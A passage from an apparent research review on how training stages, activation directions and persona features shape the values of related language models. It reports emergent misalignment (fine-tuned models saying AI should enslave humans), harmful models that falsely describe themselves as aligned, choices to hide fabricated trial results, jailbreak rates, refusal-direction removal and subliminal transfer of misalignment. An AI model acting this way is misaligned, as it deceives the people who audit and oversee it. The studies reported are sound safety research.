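In their work on synthetic personas, Minder and colleagues separated early from late exposure more strictly. They trained one model on the assistant's first-person comments throughout pretraining, and another on exactly the same comments only at the end. They then tested both on dilemmas with a risky option, such as hiding fabricated results from a drug trial so that patients could keep getting the drug. The model with early exposure chose the risky option about 19 points less often. In a pair of smaller models with less pretraining, the reduction was only about 4 points.

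This advantage appeared only when the SFT answers were in the same assistant's voice, so someone who tested only a version trained on ordinary answers might conclude that the two base models were equivalent. Early exposure also made the model better at following its written principles, and late exposure made it at least as resistant to jailbreaks as early exposure did. Both benefits depended much less on whether the SFT answers matched the assistant's voice.

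In another test, a finished assistant cited a detail it had seen only in pretraining. The comments often cited numbered articles from a constitution, a written list of the assistant's principles. Minder and colleagues removed every SFT example that cited a particular article, then asked questions to which that article applied. On average, the model with early exposure cited the missing article 21 percent as often as it did after full SFT. The ordinary model never cited it because it had never seen the article.

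These results support the OLMo 2 experiment's finding that recent safety text is enough for jailbreak resistance, but early exposure worked better for choices in moral dilemmas. *Alignment Pretraining* shows a less clear advantage for early exposure, since good documents in the final billion tokens worked almost as well as good documents throughout. The two studies may be measuring different kinds of learning, because the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* described how AI systems act in situations like those in the test, whereas Minder's dilemmas were never a target of training.

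### When differences wash out

Whether an earlier difference between models survives new training depends largely on whether that training teaches them what to do in the cases where they differ. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an invented world where a model assigns trading voyages to crews. One set of mid-training documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that gives priority to qualified crews with the fewest recent voyages, and another described dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a separate copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on each set, using 190 million tokens of mid-training.

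Both copies then learned the task from the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and the lowest price always pointed to the same crew. The examples therefore couldn't show which motive was right. In new cases where the two conflicted, each copy usually followed the motive from its own documents. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2 percent) changed to favour the opposite motive.

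| Mid-training documents | Followed that motive, ambiguous examples only (%) | Followed that motive, 2 percent opposing examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 | 13 |
| Lowest price | 92 | 46 |

A few clear examples were enough to override millions of words of earlier text. They changed what the model did, but interviewing it would not have revealed the change. The two charter models, one trained with opposing examples and one without, knew the charter's rules about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred rules to profit.

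The training method also mattered. In a Gemma 4 model, the charter documents raised the share of charter choices by 34 points when the task was taught with SFT, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did reason, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway, so it still had the information from mid-training but no longer based its choice on it.

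When the examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules, mid-training raised GLM's success on the other two from 19 to 53 percent, and a Gemma model's from 26 to 37 percent. Most of these results come from one run per condition, in a deliberately simple world. The drop from 90 to 13 percent is too large to dismiss as noise, but the smaller effects are less certain.

Other experiments suggest that the subject of post-training affects which earlier values a model keeps. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model whose mid-training included synthetic text about compassion for animals. Further training on helpful answers weakened that compassion, while training on code preserved it. The same pattern appeared with two datasets and two training methods. Code rarely raises questions about animals, whereas helpful answers may teach the model to put the user's request first.

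Earlier exposure can also make a trait harder to remove. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a single-seed experiment in which two versions of Qwen3 32B were trained further on unrelated, harmless data. Good behaviour faded in both, but it lasted better in the version that had received mid-training about that behaviour before its SFT. Minder and colleagues found something similar when they trained their finished models on 60,000 examples from an educational chemistry collection. The models with early comments still scored higher on values, but every model became much easier to jailbreak. On one set of direct harmful requests, the success rate rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2 percent.

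The evidence from large developers is mixed. Baines and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which the effects of mid-training lasted through reinforcement learning, and an OpenAI study in which they tended to disappear during reasoning training. Because reasoning models now receive so much reinforcement learning, this disagreement matters more for current models than the results from SFT alone.

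### Same weights, different behaviour

When two products use the same weights, none of the explanations above can apply, but users may still see a difference in character. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. If Fable refuses a request that Mythos accepts, the difference is weak evidence about the shared model's values, because the safeguards may have caused it.

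A safeguard can change which model replies. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June version of Fable sent queries on some topics to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, so it would hardly affect a test of humour or warmth. But in a test made up of cybersecurity questions, Opus might write a large share of the answers, and the tester would be measuring the character of two models. The filter on DeepSeek's public service caused a similar problem for comparisons of R1 and V3.

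System prompts can shrink or widen the gap between two models. On the misalignment questions in *Alignment Pretraining*, Llama 2 7B chose the misaligned action 44 percent of the time without a system prompt, compared with 15 percent for Olmo 3 7B. When the prompt described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", the rates fell to 19 and 13 percent, and the gap narrowed from 29 points to about 6.

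Chat templates can also change some behaviors while leaving others nearly the same. Minder and colleagues changed the marker that introduces the assistant's turn, without any further training. Resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in all their models, but choices in the value tests barely changed. A service that runs the right weights with a slightly wrong template could therefore make a model much easier to jailbreak while barely affecting its stated values. To compare weights fairly, researchers need to run both models themselves, with the correct template for each and the same system prompt. For closed models, they can only compare the complete products.

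### Checking a model's lineage

Published checkpoints allow the most direct check. If a developer releases the base and the model from each later stage, researchers can test when a trait appeared, or repeat the post-training from the base. Lu and colleagues could run their experiment only because OLMo 2's early checkpoints are public. But a released checkpoint may not be the one the developer used, as with InternLM2, and it doesn't reveal what text the model was trained on before that point. Scores at the SFT stage can also miss differences that matter later, such as those between the web and safety branches.

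**Weight comparison** can show whether two open models are closely related. One simple measure is:

relative change = size of the difference between the two sets of weights ÷ size of the original weights

Light post-training changes weights very little. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, DPO changed the average layer by about 0.17 percent. Models with separate pretraining runs normally have very different weights, so a tiny relative difference between two models is strong evidence that they share a starting point. A larger difference is harder to interpret, because a long run of continued pretraining also moves a model away from its original base.

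Even precise weight measurements reveal little about character. DPO moved the web and safety branches by almost exactly the same amount, although refusal fell 8 points more in one than in the other. A direction inside the network that other work had linked to refusal did not clearly separate the branches either. Weight comparison also misses distillation, such as R1's training on text that R1-Zero had written. The method needs both sets of weights, which rules out Meta's unpublished version of Maverick and nearly all commercial models.

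Researchers can also look for traces of particular documents. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares an OLMo 2 1B model that saw certain documents once during mid-training with a control model that did not. After the official SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, about 89 percent of the average trace remained, but the evidence for any one document was weak. The test ranked a seen document above an unseen one about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unseen documents, it caught fewer than 5 percent of seen ones.

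Combining many documents would give a clearer answer. The average trace was 0.55 times the variation between pairs, so with 100 independent pairs it would be about 5.5 standard errors from zero. This could help test whether one sibling received extra mid-training on a known collection. Investigators would first need to guess which collection to look for, and they would rarely have a control model that differed only in whether it had seen the documents.

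Model cards, the documents developers publish with their models, can cover things that no test of the weights reveals, such as which model wrote the training answers or which filter runs in the public service. For many closed models, they are also the only evidence of a shared base. Outsiders can't confirm that Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so they have to rely on Anthropic's statement. But developers can leave things out, as Perplexity did with the source of R1 1776's new answers.

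A useful model card would identify the exact checkpoint that post-training started from, any further pretraining, and the models whose answers went into the data. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report the text a model was trained on last alongside its test scores. That line would have revealed a difference between their own web and safety branches that the tests after SFT missed.

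## What related models share inside the network

Researchers can also look inside two related networks to check which structures behind a behaviour were already present in the base. Comparing the weights reveals little about character, so most of this work compares *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. At each layer, the activations for one word form a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space.

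### Directions for truth and refusal

When a model processes true and false statements, its activations differ in a fairly consistent way. Researchers summarise the difference as a direction:

truthfulness direction = average activation on true statements − average activation on false statements

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, computed this direction for the Llama 3.1 8B base and two of its descendants, Meta's Instruct model and the SFT version of Tülu 3. The three directions were very similar. Across six sets of statements, the base model's direction sorted true from false in the Instruct model with an accuracy between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than the Instruct model's own direction. When used for *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, the base model's direction flipped the Instruct model's answers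 between "true" and "false" about as well as the Instruct model's own direction did.

Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. This time the base's direction had little in common with the others. The table shows how often the Instruct model refused when they removed each direction from its activations or added it.

| Direction used | Harmful requests refused after removing it (%) | Harmless requests refused after adding it (%) |
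|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 0 |
| Instruct's own | 1 | 100 |
| Tülu 3 SFT's | 36 | 98 |
| Base's | 95 | 8 |

The Instruct model therefore inherited how it represents truth from the base, whereas post-training largely installed how it refuses. However, the base's refusal direction was weak even in the base, which refused only 21 percent of harmful requests and still refused 17 percent after the direction was removed. Adding it to the Tülu 3 model did make that model refuse 85 percent of harmless requests. An Instruct model's refusal direction is effective in its base, and transfers better than the base's direction does to the Instruct model. The base may already be able to refuse, and post-training may mainly teach the model when to do so.

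Measurement noise probably doesn't explain the difference between the refusal directions. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that refusal directions hardly changed under resampling, except in some layers of Qwen3 8B. But a single direction may be too simple a summary of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each category of request.

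Laubrock found that post-training can change how a model uses information it already holds, so a model that inherits a truthfulness direction from its base doesn't necessarily inherit honesty.

### Insecure code and secure code

Some differences between related models are unplanned. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained insecure code and didn't warn the user. They fine-tuned another copy on secure answers to the same tasks.

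The copy of GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave harmful answers to 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers, and the copy trained on secure code showed no similar change. The newer GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers about 50 percent of the time after training on insecure code. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

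The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for vulnerable code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns from both the content of its answers and the intent they imply.

GPT-4o was already a finished assistant, so its safety training might have been necessary for the misalignment to appear. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The trained models answered every question with code, so the researchers placed the test questions inside a web-programming task. Models trained on insecure code often gave misaligned answers, while those trained on secure code did not. The exact rates are less reliable because a line of code that displays "join my cult" can count as both insecure code and misalignment.

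### Persona features

To compute a direction, researchers must know in advance which property to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* avoids this by learning to express each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Each direction is called a *feature*, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it most.

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data. The researchers then compared the model before and after training on bad advice, a method called *model diffing*. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the training, steered the model with each and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding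 it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm.

In OpenAI's explanation, which resembles the persona selection model, the characters that a model learns in pretraining include villains. Villains are more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens a villain character, including its other habits. The change was easy to undo, which supports this explanation. Training on fewer than 150 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment.

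Related models can also differ internally before behavioural tests show any difference. When only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, the toxic-persona feature was already more active, although the model still scored zero for misalignment.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the method to four open models. From each they trained one version on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on sound advice from the same field, then calculated:

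activation shift = feature's average activity in the misaligned version − its average activity in the aligned version

Subtracting the aligned version cancels changes caused only by training on medicine or law. The researchers then steered the aligned versions with promising features, allowing at most 10 percent of the answers to be incoherent.

| Model | Highest misalignment from training (%) | Highest misalignment from steering one feature (%) |
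|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0 | 62.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.7 | 16.3 |

Steering also worked in reverse, reducing misalignment in some of the harmful versions to about 1 percent.

To find out where these features come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated them most. They used Olmo's public collection because the four models' own pretraining data is unpublished. Many of the documents they found concerned villains, domination or manipulation. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents produced little coherent misalignment. But when a language model turned the same themes into questions and answers, training on them raised Gemma 3's rate of coherent misalignment to 10.4 percent, compared with 4.0 percent for questions and answers based on random documents. The researchers suggest that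 fine-tuning attaches a character formed in pretraining to the role of assistant. If so, post-training selects a character that the base model already contains.

This kind of diffing finds existing features that became stronger or weaker, but it can miss new ones. A *crosscoder* learns one set of features for the base and chat models together, then sorts them into shared, base-only and chat-only. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) warns that a crosscoder can label a concept chat-only when the base model represents the same concept with a different combination of features. Such errors would overstate how many new concepts post-training created.

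### How far to trust a feature's name

A name like "toxic persona" is someone's interpretation of a set of examples. Language models write many of the descriptions, and researchers then choose the ones that sound relevant. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that this process is subjective.

Steering answers part of the objection, because it tests what a feature does regardless of how it is described. In three of the four models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features that had shifted about as much during training. The highest misalignment rates from these features averaged 0.2 percent or less, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the features chosen by description. The descriptions are therefore informative, but only about a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment at all. Without a steering test, a sinister description is weak evidence that a feature causes misalignment.

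Steering with a feature doesn't prove that the feature's name is right. Steering with OpenAI's toxic-persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, so "toxic" describes only some kinds of bad behaviour. A successful intervention also doesn't show that fine-tuning worked through the same feature, because several different interventions can evidently suppress the same behaviour. In Llama, for example, strengthening a feature linked to the assistant's role cut misalignment after medical training from 22.9 to 1.7 percent.

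### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

If training on bad advice gave a model one consistent villainous character, the model should also describe itself as a villain. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this on six models trained from Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, each on a different kind of harmful data. In 150 trials, each model read descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and chose the one it resembled more. The researchers also asked each model 350 other questions, ten times each, and scored the most harmful answer to each one.

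| Training data | Chose the misaligned description (%) | Questions with a harmful answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or sports advice | 96–100 | 87–93 |
| Insecure code | 0 | 65 |
| Legal advice | 0 | 92 |
| Security advice | 0 | 97 |

Three of the models behaved harmfully but identified with the aligned system every time. They also tended to disown their harmful answers. When the insecure-code model was shown one of its own very harmful answers beside an alternative, it picked its own as the more likely one only 14 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for its harmless answers.

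All six models were trained from the same base, so the training data determined whether a model's self-description followed its behaviour. An auditor who only interviewed the legal-advice model, for example, would have judged it safe. In a preliminary look at the activations, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were almost at right angles within each model. This may explain the mismatch, because it would allow training to change one without the other.

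### Traits that pass through numbers

Related models can also pass traits to each other through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, who named the effect *subliminal learning*. They prompted GPT-4.1 to have a favourite, such as owls or a certain tree, and had this *teacher* write only numbers. They then trained a *student* model on the numbers. When asked later, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when the teacher had no favourite.

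A misaligned teacher also passed its misalignment on to the student, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

A simple calculation in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows why shared starting weights help. Suppose training has moved the teacher a distance *ε* from the starting weights in direction *d*, where *d* has length 1. A student at the same starting point takes a small training step *s*. Then:

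change in squared distance from the teacher = |*s*|² − 2*ε*(*s* · *d*)

The term *s* · *d* measures how far the step goes in the teacher's direction. If *ε* is 1 and the student takes a step of length 0.1, with a component of 0.03 in the teacher's direction, the squared distance between them falls from 1 to 0.95. The student becomes more like the teacher in general, including in its preference for owls.

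Training on the teacher's numbers is likely to move a student with the same starting weights partly towards favouring owls, because whatever made the teacher favour owls also slightly changed its numbers. For that student, making the same internal change is an easy way to reproduce those numbers. In a model with different weights, a change that produces the same numbers may have nothing to do with owls.

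Cloud's teacher got its trait from a prompt instead of new weights, but a similar argument applies. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such a prompt acts much like adding a direction to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a closely matching direction. When they removed the direction from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. Directions from Olmo 3 helped predict numbers across its Instruct and Think models, which share a base, but not numbers written by Qwen.

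But a shared base is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made small base models favour an animal and varied what the teacher and student models shared. They looked for students that favoured the animal more than every control student did. In the table, "initial weights" are the random values before pretraining, and "gain" is the rise in the probability of naming the animal.

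| What the Pythia models shared | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same finished base | 97 | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |

Unrelated models usually passed on very little, though the largest gain in the last row was 61 points. In a second family, OLMo, the median gain was 9.6 points when the models shared a base and between 2.1 and 3.4 when they did not. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that had also damaged the student's language ability.

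Researchers also disagree about how often subliminal learning would occur in ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared under full fine-tuning. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a student on about 26,000 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. The student named cats 3 percent of the time after full fine-tuning and 87 percent of the time with the smallest LoRA adapter. But they found that full fine-tuning can also pass on the trait if the student sees far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed subliminal learning under full fine-tuning too.

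How strongly an inherited preference shows up can depend on the system prompt used in the test. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 percent with an empty one. The model's rate before this training was 8.9 percent, so a test with an empty system prompt would have missed nearly all of the inherited preference.

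Subliminal learning is another reason not to treat DeepSeek's R1 and V3 as independent. One model could have picked up some of their common traits from the other by training on its answers about mathematics or code, where nobody reading the data would notice those traits.
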